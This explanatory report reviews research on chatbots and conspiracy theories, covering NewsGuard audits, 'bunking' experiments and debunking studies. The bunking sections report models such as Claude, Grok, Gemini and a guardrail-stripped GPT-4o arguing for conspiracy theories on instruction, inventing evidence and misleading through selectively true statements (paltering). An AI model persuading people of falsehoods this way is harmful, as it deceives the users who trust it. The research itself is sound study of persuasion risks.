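Chatbots were nearly twice as likely to repeat a falsehood in August 2025 as a year earlier, and the headline reported that the problem had nearly doubled. They were also more likely to debunk a falsehood. NewsGuard's July audit counted refusals as failures, and by that rule the failure rate fell from 49 to 35 per cent over the year. If refusals are excluded, the share of false answers rose from 26 to 35 per cent. All three calculations are correct, and which one to use depends on whether a refusal harms the user.

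Much of the sharp change between July and August 2025 probably came from the choice of claims. NewsGuard puts ten false claims to each chatbot, phrasing each one neutrally, as if it were true, and in a form designed to get around the guardrails, which gives 30 answers per chatbot (TechBriefly, 2025). The Decoder reports August 2025 error rates of 10 per cent for Claude and 16.67 per cent for Gemini, which would be three and five wrong answers. Because every chatbot faces the same ten claims, two or three difficult ones can raise the average for all of them.

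NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate for eleven chatbots at just over 28 per cent in January 2026. With samples like these, it is unclear whether the chatbots had improved since the previous August or the claims were easier.

*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported in August 2026 on another NewsGuard audit, in which refusals had an even larger effect. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Such a refusal does not give the user a falsehood, but it may still serve a government that wants to prevent discussion of subjects such as Taiwan.

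These rates measure how often chatbots give false answers, not how many users they mislead. If a million people asked a chatbot about a false claim, 20 per cent of them got a false answer and one in ten of those believed it, the chatbot would have misled 20,000 people, or 2 per cent. An audit can estimate only the 20 per cent, and its estimate is probably too high if it includes attempts to defeat the guardrails.

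### New claims, other languages and search

A chatbot with web search depends on what others have published. During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a story spread that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The airline Cargolux denied that any of its flights had entered Iranian airspace, but The Telegraph and an Australian news site had carried the story, and chatbots repeated it. NewsGuard said that such models usually reflect what is most widespread online. A careful person searching the web could have made the same mistake.

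The only web pages about an obscure claim may come from the people who invented it. NewsGuard asked chatbots in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek cited a Russian state news site for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Microsoft's Copilot cited a site from a network of 13 fake news outlets.

FitzGerald and colleagues found firmer rebuttals of the 9/11 theory than of the claim that Trump had staged the attempt on his life. This may be because years of investigations and fact-checks had addressed the 9/11 theory, while the claim about Trump was only four months old. By the same reasoning, a chatbot will probably debunk the QAnon cabal theory easily but could do worse with a new prediction from an account like MrPool on the day it appears.

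The same chatbot's results can vary with language and settings. Euronews (2025) reports that NewsGuard found the same 37 per cent rate of falsehoods for the French company Mistral in 2024 and 2025. In a different test, covered by Les Echos, Mistral's chatbot repeated false claims about France and the Macrons 58 per cent of the time in English but 31 per cent in French. Mistral attributed the problem to differences between assistants with and without web search.

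Two tests from August 2026 show how much such choices can affect the overall impression. In a test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked foreign falsehoods and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries in search results did worse. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about AI-generated images, wars and quarrels in the royal family, and counted 39 major errors over five months, although later answers corrected some of them. The two results are not directly comparable, because a count of errors is not a failure rate, the subjects differed, and Full Fact chose fakes and false claims that it was investigating at the time.

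Full Fact found that models sometimes gave misinformation about a claim even after it had published a fact-check, as well as before. Images seem to be a particular weakness. An earlier Full Fact investigation found that the AI summaries in Google Lens, an image search tool, gave false information about viral videos that supposedly showed the wars in Ukraine and Gaza or the Air India crash of June 2025.

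Full Fact has since set up a benchmark to test chatbots over time, and titled its first report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. If answers can change that quickly, an audit that asks each question once may record a mistake that other users would not see, or miss one that they would.

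## Experiments in which AI argues for a conspiracy theory

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* describes four experiments in which language models argued with a total of 3,996 American adults who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Unlike auditors of chatbots, who already know the right answers, these participants could be misled. In the first two experiments, a model arguing for a theory raised belief in it about as much as the same model lowered belief when it argued against one.

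### How the experiments worked

The researchers use "bunking" to mean having an AI argue for a conspiracy theory, the opposite of debunking. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. A model condensed the description into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 could continue.

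The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. The conversation opened with the participant's description, so the chatbot could address that person's reasons from its first reply. Participants could send up to ten messages and could stop after two. On average they sent four or five, about 120 words in all. The AI wrote about 820 words per conversation in the first experiment and about 2,580 in the last. Afterwards, participants rated the same sentence again.

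Using undecided people made the comparison between bunking and debunking fair. If the researchers had tried bunking on sceptics and debunking on believers, differences between the two groups could have explained the result. But because the experiments left out sceptics and believers, they can't show whether an AI could win over someone who finds QAnon absurd, or harden the views of someone who has followed Q since 2017.

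The theories people chose also varied in plausibility. Some chose the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, while others chose a laboratory origin for COVID-19, which many scientists regard as possible. The researchers treat conspiracy theories as a stand-in for poorly supported claims. That is reasonable for most of the theories chosen, but a rise in belief did not always make a person's views less accurate.

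### Results with and without guardrails

For the first experiment, with 1,092 people, the safety research organisation FAR.AI supplied a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost all its guardrails removed. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.7 points on average when the model argued for it ("bunking") and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it ("debunking"). The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance.

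One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people rose from 49 to 99. Changes that large were unusual, and they were more common when the AI argued against a theory (debunking) than when it argued for one (bunking). Debunking moved 16 per cent of people by at least 40 points, compared with 8 per cent for bunking. Bunking more often persuaded people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to mostly abandon it.

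Results also varied by subject. Belief that the American government was behind the 9/11 attacks rose by 19 points after bunking and fell by 26 after debunking. For theories about manipulated American elections, which many QAnon followers share, bunking raised belief by 13.6 points, but debunking lowered it by only 5.6, a drop that could be due to chance. These groups had only 43 and 56 people, so the contrast between them is weak evidence that election theories are harder to debunk.

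No group rated a theory twice without hearing an argument, which weakens the claim that bunking and debunking are equally powerful. If second ratings tend to be one point higher whatever happens in between, debunking would have a slightly larger true effect, at 13.1 points compared with 12.7 for bunking. The 25.8-point gap between the two groups would stay the same, so there is little doubt that the AI changed people's answers.

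The second experiment repeated the first with 814 people and the standard version of GPT-4o, with OpenAI's guardrails in place. Arguing for a conspiracy theory ("bunking") raised belief in it by 11.9 points, and debunking lowered belief by 12.9. The standard model promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the altered one.

Most chatbots rebutted conspiracy theories when FitzGerald and colleagues questioned them while posing as a curious user, but here the researchers had instructed the model to promote the theory and allowed it to make up evidence. Guardrails that work when a curious user asks questions may do nothing to stop someone who can write the model's instructions.

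Participants in both experiments preferred the bunking AI to the debunking AI. In the first, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI, and said it gave them more new information. They also found it more collaborative, probably because it agreed with suspicions they already had. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after bunking. A company that relied on user ratings to spot a misleading chatbot would probably miss it.

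*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which people placed more trust in a more conversational chatbot, even when its information was badly wrong. Giving them a way to check its claims made them more sceptical.

### Correcting a belief the AI had just created

Everyone in the bunking group learned afterwards that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level in the first experiment and about 3 points below in the second.

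There was no sign of the continued influence effect, but the correction had unusual advantages. It came within minutes, answered the exact claims the person had just read, and came with a warning that the first AI had been trying to mislead them. Someone who hears a conspiracy theory from a chatbot at home is unlikely to get any of these advantages.

In the fourth experiment, the debunking group also had a corrective conversation, and the effect of debunking persisted afterward. This makes it less likely that a second AI simply reverses whatever effect the first one had.

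### Truth constraint and paltering

In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments (a truth constraint). Debunking worked as well as before, but the effect of bunking, or arguing for the conspiracy theory, fell by about two thirds.

Part of the loss came from the 14.8 per cent of bunking conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, it rose by about 7.6 points, 64 per cent of the effect in the second experiment. The overall average was a rise of about 4.3 points (0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4), compared with 11.9 without the constraint.

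The researchers recruited participants for the second and third experiments separately rather than assigning them at random, and those in the third were about eleven years younger on average. That probably doesn't explain the result, since debunking was equally effective in both groups and age did not predict how easily the AI changed people's minds. The researchers also did not preregister the third experiment separately, though they reused the second one's procedure and analysis.

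A truth constraint also depends on whoever writes the instructions, and a propagandist would leave it out. It is more useful as evidence that a developer could build a similar restriction into a model without making the model worse at debunking.

The constraint did not eliminate bunking because an AI can mislead people without stating anything false, which is called paltering. For example, a chatbot could tell someone that Jeffrey Epstein knew powerful people in both parties, that he died in prison soon after his arrest, and that the government later refused to publish everything it held on him. These statements are all true, and together they suggest that someone had him killed and that officials are hiding it, but none of them is evidence of murder.

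Most of what the bunking AI wrote was accurate even when it was free to lie. In the first experiment, an automated fact-checker rated 26.5 per cent of its supporting claims as false, compared with 11.8 per cent for the debunking AI. In the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 in the third.

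These figures are consistent with paltering but don't prove it, because a conversation with a high average score may still contain one false claim that accounted for most of the persuasion. But if paltering is responsible, checking claims one at a time will miss the problem.

### Four newer models

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people were assigned to one of four models, all among the most advanced at the time. The researchers kept each company's normal guardrails but allowed the models to invent evidence. The false claims in the table are those that supported the model's assigned side.

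| Model | Tried to promote the theory when told to | False claims when told to promote it | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

When told to promote the theory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6 per cent. People therefore came away believing it less, as people in the debunking group did. The other three models also lowered belief when told to debunk the theory, by between 17 and 25 points.

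Claude made far fewer false claims than Gemini or Grok but raised belief at least as much. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result gives no reason to think that a model must lie constantly to persuade. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health. When told to manipulate people on policy questions, Gemini used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3 per cent of its replies. When given only a goal to pursue, it used them in 8.8 per cent but was about equally persuasive on those questions.

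The three models that complied had larger effects than GPT-4o. They also wrote about twice as much per conversation as standard GPT-4o and were tested on different participants, so their greater ability may not explain the difference.

How willing a model is to promote a claim depends heavily on the subject. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by FAR.AI in February 2026, tested whether models would argue for things like radicalisation and child sexual abuse. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never did, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Claude's 97 per cent compliance on conspiracy theories suggests that Anthropic had treated them as a much smaller risk, or had not trained the model to recognise this kind of request.

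In a five-week course project, Begmuratov gave 100 statements promoting conspiracy theories to four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The models attempted to argue for the statements in 85 to 100 per cent of cases. The project did not measure whether anybody would have believed the arguments.

Results for named models also become outdated quickly. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with version 3.1 while data collection for the fourth experiment was still under way. GPT-5.2's behaviour is evidence that a capable model can resist instructions to promote conspiracy theories, but it doesn't guarantee that OpenAI's later models will.

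### What people would say in public

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it. Five language models judged which side each post took. They agreed with a human coder 87 per cent of the time on a sample of 150 posts.

The researchers counted people as willing to post for or against a theory if they put their chance of doing so above 50. Debunking cut the share willing to post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share willing to post against it by 22.2 points. Bunking raised the share willing to post in favour by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, the share fell by 20.8 points.

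*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* reports that debunking had roughly three times the effect of bunking (arguing for the conspiracy theory) on what people would post when counting only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, and 28 times the effect when counting all conversations. The larger ratio is a poor measure of persuasion because GPT-5.2's refusals nearly cancelled out the effect of the other three models. The simple average of the four models' changes in willingness to post in favour is only about 0.1 percentage points, and dividing by a number so close to zero gives a huge ratio.

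People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they privately suspect, because spreading a false story can damage their reputation. The data fit this explanation, since the advantage of debunking was just as large among people whose own belief had not moved towards the AI's side. Someone might still suspect a plot behind 9/11 but, after hearing good objections, prefer not to say so under their own name.

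Since the posts were imaginary, participants may also have been trying to look sensible to the researchers. The researchers reply that this should also have affected the belief ratings, which bunking clearly raised. This reply is only partly convincing, because people are more cautious in a public post than in a private rating.

It is unclear how much this caution would protect the sites where QAnon grew. Users of 4chan and 8kun post anonymously and have little reputation to lose. A small minority of users wrote most of the material in the QAnon forums on Reddit and Voat, so a theory can spread even if the average person would rather not post about it.

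### Articles and posts written by AI

Earlier experiments tested text that people could read but not reply to. In December 2021 Goldstein and colleagues showed American adults articles from covert Iranian and Russian propaganda campaigns, along with articles GPT-3 wrote on the same six subjects. One subject was the claim that the United States had faked reports of a chemical attack in Syria, which is itself a conspiracy theory.

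Among people who had not read an article, 24.4 per cent agreed with its main claim, compared with 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version and 47.4 per cent of those who read the original. Agreement reached 52.7 per cent when a fluent English speaker improved the instructions given to GPT-3 and the researchers picked the best of its three articles on each subject. These figures are percentages of people who agreed, so they aren't comparable with the points in the bunking experiments.

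GPT-3's advantage over people in writing convincing false tweets was smaller than the headlines about it implied. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that readers scored 0.92 at recognising false tweets written by people and 0.89 at recognising those written by GPT-3.

DC Weekly, a website run as part of a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from other sites, and then it began using AI to rewrite them. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) found that after the change the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before it. The researchers surveyed 880 Americans using 20 of the site's articles about the war in Ukraine. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive than the older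 ones, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site equally credible.

Other things may have changed at DC Weekly at the same time, so AI may not account for all of the extra output. Most of the rewritten articles were background material meant to make the site look like a genuine newspaper. The site's best-known success was an invented story that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media, so much of its reach came from human users.

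Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested a cheaper technique, paraphrasing, on material closer to QAnon. Campaigns often have many accounts post the same message word for word. The researchers took such messages from #StopTheSteal, whose supporters claimed that Trump lost the 2020 election because of fraud, and #Plandemic, whose supporters claimed that an elite was using COVID-19 for profit and power. They had ChatGPT reword the messages and showed 1,200 people either the original repeated posts, the reworded versions or unrelated posts.

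Compared with unrelated posts, the reworded ones made people think more of the public agreed with the campaign's story, but did not clearly increase belief in it. An exploratory analysis found that belief in the exact claims rose more among Republicans than among Democrats. Identical posts, unlike reworded ones, made people less willing to share the message. Direct comparisons of the two kinds of post mostly found no significant difference, so rewording seems to give a campaign a modest advantage at best.

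Conversation is not always more persuasive than reading. In the public policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, people who talked to Gemini were more likely to change their view or agree to sign a petition than people who read one-sided information cards, but not clearly more likely to donate part of their payment. On health, when Gemini was given a goal but not instructed to manipulate, it was worse than the cards at strengthening a view people already held.

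Comparisons with human persuaders are also mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI changed people's answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for human persuaders. It concludes that AI is at least as persuasive as non-experts. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, although they did better in three of twelve comparisons.

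### From an experiment to a population

The people in the bunking experiments had signed up for paid research that required them to talk to a chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured how hard it is to start such conversations outside an experiment. They bought advertisements on Meta's services offering people a dollar to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

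They estimated that chatbots could win over a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video advertising. The comparison favours chatbots because it assumes that a conversation works as well in ordinary life as in an experiment, while an advertisement keeps only 1 per cent of its experimental effect. The campaign experts they consulted gave a median estimate of 14 per cent for advertisements, which would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per voter.

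It is also unclear how long a belief created by bunking would last. Costello and colleagues found that the effect of their 2024 debunking conversations lasted at least two months, but no one has run a comparable test of bunking. Researchers can't ethically leave people misled for that long, so they correct the false beliefs straight away.

Experiments on ordinary politics give conflicting hints about how long a belief in a conspiracy theory would last after an AI argued for it. Chen and colleagues found that a little over half of a chatbot's effect on views about immigration remained after five weeks. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o's voice mode, the effect of a conversation had almost disappeared after one week. Belief in a conspiracy theory might last longer than either effect if the person joins a group of believers, or fade faster if friends make fun of it.

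In a pooled analysis of the four bunking experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, but those who used it often were harder to persuade. The people most likely to encounter a misleading chatbot may therefore not be the easiest to persuade. Political views made no reliable difference. All the participants were American, and results may differ elsewhere. In the Google DeepMind experiments, people in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

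If 1 per cent of American adults had a bunking conversation like the one in the first experiment and nobody else was affected, average belief among all adults would rise by 0.01 × 13.7, or about 0.14 points on the 100-point scale. If only half the effect lasted, the rise would be 0.07 points. Even this assumes that everyone in the 1 per cent started out undecided. At the response rate Chen and colleagues found, a campaign that showed its advertisement to every adult in the country would still get fewer than 1 per cent of them to talk.

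But the average can be small even when the change is large among the roughly 2.6 million people in that 1 per cent. If the owner of a chatbot that people already use told it to promote a theory, and 30 per cent of adults discussed that theory with it, the same arithmetic would give a rise of about 4 points. That is an upper estimate, since many of those people would already have made up their minds, and users or journalists might well notice what the chatbot was doing.

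## Experiments in which AI argues against a conspiracy theory

The bunking experiments grew out of a study published in *Science* in September 2024, in which an AI argued only against conspiracy theories, with people who already believed them. The study reported that a conversation of about eight minutes reduced belief by a fifth, far more than most earlier corrections had. *Science* has since warned readers about errors in the data. Later experiments have found the same kind of effect, though often a smaller one.

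### The 2024 study

To test their idea that earlier corrections had been too generic, Costello and colleagues recruited Americans through a paid survey service. They followed much the same procedure as the later bunking experiments. Each participant described a conspiracy theory and their reasons for believing it, then rated a one-sentence summary of it before and after a conversation with an AI. The main difference was that the analysis included only people whose first rating was 50 or above.

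The researchers randomly assigned each believer to a debunking conversation or a control conversation about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. For the debunking group, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo the participant's reasons and rating and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the participant to give up the belief. The participant and the model then exchanged messages for three rounds.

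Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Belief in the debunking groups fell by 21 and 19 per cent from its starting level, so someone who began at 80 would typically end at about 64.

The researchers contacted people from the first experiment after ten days and after two months, and found that belief had not gone back up. About a third did not take part the second time. Even if all of them had returned to their original level of belief, the effect would be about 11 points (0.68 × 16.8).

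The conversations also slightly weakened belief in theories they did not cover. Participants in the first experiment rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after talking to the AI. Average belief in these fell by 3 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. In the debunking group, it was still 2.5 points below its starting level two months later. This could matter for QAnon, whose followers tend to hold many such beliefs, but the effect is small.

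Participants in the second experiment said they would be more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. The researchers also tried to measure behavior by having GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each person's theory and asking whether they would sign it. They dropped this measure because raters judged that only about half of the petitions opposed the theory. For example, a participant who thought the government was hiding aliens got a petition calling for more openness about aliens.

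A professional fact-checker reviewed a small sample of 128 claims from the model's conversations and rated 127 as true and one as misleading.

About 1 per cent of participants in the second experiment named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret research on mind control. Their belief rose slightly on average, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, so the result is weak evidence of whether the AI would leave a true belief alone. The AI's instructions were to argue against whatever the person believed.

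The theories closest to QAnon were about fraud in the 2020 election, where the effect was 10.6 points, and COVID-19, where it was 11.8. But the researchers did not recruit people active in conspiracy groups, as many QAnon followers are. Among participants who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, the effect was 5.8 points, less than half the average in either experiment.

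### The expression of concern

In June 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern, a notice that alerts readers to possible problems while a journal investigates. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan describes two faults. The researchers applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently between the paper and the published code, and a mistake in merging code added extra rows to the public dataset. As a result, some exact figures were hard to reproduce.

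The researchers had reported the problems to the journal themselves, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. They sent *Science* the raw data and a corrected analysis, and said the new results matched the old ones in direction, statistical significance and approximate size.

On 29 September Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected files to the public data archive they created in 2024. The main analyses now include 2,044 people, compared with 2,190 in the paper, and the average fall in belief is still about 20 per cent. As of early December, *Science* does not appear to have published a correction or lifted the notice. This report uses the original detailed figures from the 2024 study, so some may change slightly.

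Losing 7 per cent of the participants is unlikely to erase an effect this large. But the researchers who made the errors are also the ones who say the findings stand, so replications by others are more valuable.

### Replications by other researchers

Brendan Nyhan, co-author of the 2010 study on backfiring corrections, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College. The article gives no figures for either experiment.

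In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans and Britons with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. Each participant named a conspiracy theory about the disease, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then argued against it for three rounds. Belief fell by 7.1 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and rose by 0.8 in the control group.

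The 7.9-point effect is smaller than either result from 2024. The researchers expected this, because a theory about a recent disease and a vaccine matters more to most people than one about President Kennedy's assassination, the most common subject in the original study. After talking to the AI, 12 per cent of believers rated their theory below the midpoint, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the control group, or roughly one extra sceptic for every nine conversations.

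Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, used data from debunkbot.com, a public website where anyone could argue with the original study's AI. The site had received more than 30,000 visitors by January 2025, though most left without finishing a conversation. Of the people included in the analysis, 61 per cent became less certain of their theory, 23 per cent did not change and 17 per cent became more certain.

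Dollman calls this a replication, but the website had no control group. Many visitors were testing the bot with theories they didn't believe. Six per cent rated their theory at 0 both before and after, and some claimed that birds aren't real. The visitors were also unusual in that about 68 per cent leaned towards the Democrats and more had a doctorate than had only finished high school. About a third of the people who completed a conversation would not let researchers use their data, and they may well have been the most suspicious. The figures are better evidence of who uses such a website than of how well the AI persuades believers.

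### Which part of the conversation changes minds

The 2024 study could not show why the conversations worked, because the AI had not only given people facts but also been polite, patient and extremely wordy. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) therefore ran eight versions of the conversation with 1,290 believers, changing one feature at a time.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
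|---|---|
| Nothing: the standard conversation | 10.9 points |
| Told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them | 11.6 points |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 points |
| Presented the conversation to participants as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Left participants' evidence out of the sentence they rated | 13.3 points |
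| Had participants rate the theory before giving their evidence | 10.3 points |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Two of the changes tested whether the original results came from the way the researchers measured belief. For example, the AI might summarise someone's view as "NASA faked the Moon landings, as the waving flag shows", then explain that a rod held the flag out. The person might lower their rating because the flag no longer convinces them, while still thinking that NASA faked the landings. If this explained the original results, leaving such evidence out of the rated sentence should have made the effect smaller, but it did not.

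Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The AI still said that the theory was false, but it relied on analogies and appeals to emotion. In 91 per cent of these conversations, it used its first message to ask the participant to think about the people affected, such as the victims of 9/11. It made less than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

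The 2025 version of *Just the facts*, which had 1,297 participants, reported that the AI had no effect on belief in conspiracy theories when it could not use counterevidence. The revised analysis shows a small fall in belief, but part of that may be the drift that occurs when people rate anything twice.

Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half of the standard effect, so friendliness or length could still contribute modestly. The ban also removed several things at once, including facts, sources and logical argument, so the experiment can't show which of them people found convincing.

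Other results from the experiment support the researchers' explanation. Belief fell further when the AI's first message relied more on evidence or credible sources, but building rapport and telling stories made no clear difference. Most of the people who changed their ratings said that the facts and logic had persuaded them. The findings about the first message are correlations, and people's explanations rely on recollection, so both are weaker evidence than the randomized comparison.

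A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was necessary to reduce belief. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, by 11.8 after a single message answering the participant's reasons, and by 1.4 after a conversation about something else. The single message had an estimated 79 per cent of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58 to 101 per cent, so most of the effect may not require a conversation.

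However, even the single message answered the participant's own reasons. No version used an equally detailed argument written for everyone instead. The experiments therefore support the importance of evidence better than they support the original idea that tailoring it to each person makes it persuasive.

### When people think the AI is a human

People might accept a correction from an AI because they think a machine has no political side. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, but everyone was talking to GPT-4o. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on average, with no significant difference between the two groups.

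Some participants in the expert group did not believe the label. When asked about the conversation, 45 per cent clearly wrote about their partner as a human, while 21 per cent suspected an AI. The results did not change when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI.

Ballot and colleagues found that an AI reduced belief more when participants were told it was human. They had expected people to listen more readily to an AI on a sensitive subject such as health. They told some participants that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and had the AI make occasional spelling mistakes to keep up the pretence. Compared with the control group, belief fell by 13.8 points when the partner was labelled human and 7.9 when it was labelled AI. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral.

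Part of that gap may exist because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which may have left an unusually trusting group under the human label. They made no similar exclusion under the AI label. The excluded and retained participants had similar ages, education and starting beliefs, but the researchers had no measure of how trusting either group was.

The two studies disagree, but neither found that hiding the AI label weakened the effect, as it should have if the label were responsible. A human with the same arguments might do as well, but few people could produce detailed replies about aircraft trails, the Kennedy assassination and voting machines on demand.

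### Antisemitic theories and election denial

Conspiracy theories tied to prejudice or party loyalty are a hard test of AI's arguments, because believers' group identity may make them resist correction. Antisemitic theories are important to the study of QAnon because its story of a secret cabal that preys on children resembles much older accusations against Jews.

In a preregistered experiment, 1,224 American adults who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or took part in one of two control conditions. The debunking conversation substantially reduced belief. It also made people who started with an unfavourable view of Jews somewhat more favourable, even though the AI's task was to correct the theory.

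Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested whether AI could weaken a belief tied to party loyalty. Before the 2024 election, they ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. One version of the AI tailored its argument to the participant's information and another to their values. Both reduced confidence in the fraud claims more than a control conversation or a simple statement that the claims were wrong.

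The two versions worked about equally well. Both also checked the participant's claims against the facts, so this result is compatible with the finding that appeals to feeling achieve little. The strongest deniers changed most, although they also had the most room to move down the scale.

This much larger study outweighs the unclear result for election theories in the bunking experiments.

### Theories that are only days old

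An AI that relies on facts should struggle when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this after two shootings, the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

The Trump experiment began three days after the shooting. Investigators knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, but within a week half of Americans had heard claims that the attack was staged. Of the 789 participants, 472 held a conspiratorial view of it. The researchers assigned half the participants to argue with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for at least five rounds. A quarter read a list of 15 facts with sources, and the rest debated cats and dogs with the AI. The Kirk experiment used the same design with 1,042 believers and Gemini 2.5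 Pro.

The AI lowered participants' belief in their own theory by 7 points relative to the control group after the Trump shooting and by 7.5 points after Kirk's murder. It also lowered belief more than the list of facts did, by 5.6 and 6.5 points respectively. This second comparison is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing a personal reply against a general one, but it is imperfect because the list presented facts about the shooting without arguing against any theory.

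The AI had little information about the Trump gunman, so it relied less on facts and more on urging patience, asking questions and recommending reliable sources. It had more information in the Kirk conversations and argued much as it did about older theories. Trust in the official explanation rose by 5 points after the Kirk conversations but did not clearly change after the Trump ones, perhaps because there was little official explanation to trust.

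In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the AI wrongly said that nobody had murdered him, likely because its training text ended before September 2025. Excluding these conversations made little difference to the results. But to someone who already suspects a cover-up, a chatbot's denial of a murder seen by millions could look like evidence of one.

### Whether debunking also works as prebunking

The researchers also asked whether talking to the AI about one event made people more sceptical of conspiracy theories about the next, in which case debunking would also serve as prebunking.

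Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found an armed man hiding at his golf course in Florida. The researchers surveyed people from their first experiment about this second incident. Those who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of saying that the truth would stay hidden from most people. But only 270 of the original believers took part, and the researchers had not preregistered this experiment.

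The result was weaker after Kirk's murder. A gunman attacked a Mormon church in Michigan less than three weeks later, and people who had talked to the AI were just as likely as others to believe in a conspiracy behind that attack. Their belief in other popular theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for who had returned to the survey.

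A language model can also write a prebunking message directly, in seconds, so the message could reach people before a rumour does. The success of the single message in *Just the Facts* does not show that this would work, because the AI wrote each believer's message after they had explained their reasons. Prebunking requires guessing which reasons people will find convincing and, for a QAnon prediction that nobody has posted yet, guessing the prediction too.

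### Whether participants just said what the researchers wanted

Participants may have lowered their ratings partly to please the researchers, which psychologists call a demand effect. The best evidence against this comes from the conversations in which the AI used no evidence or reasoning. The AI's aim was just as obvious there, so a wish to please should have produced a similar fall in belief, but belief fell only about a third as much.

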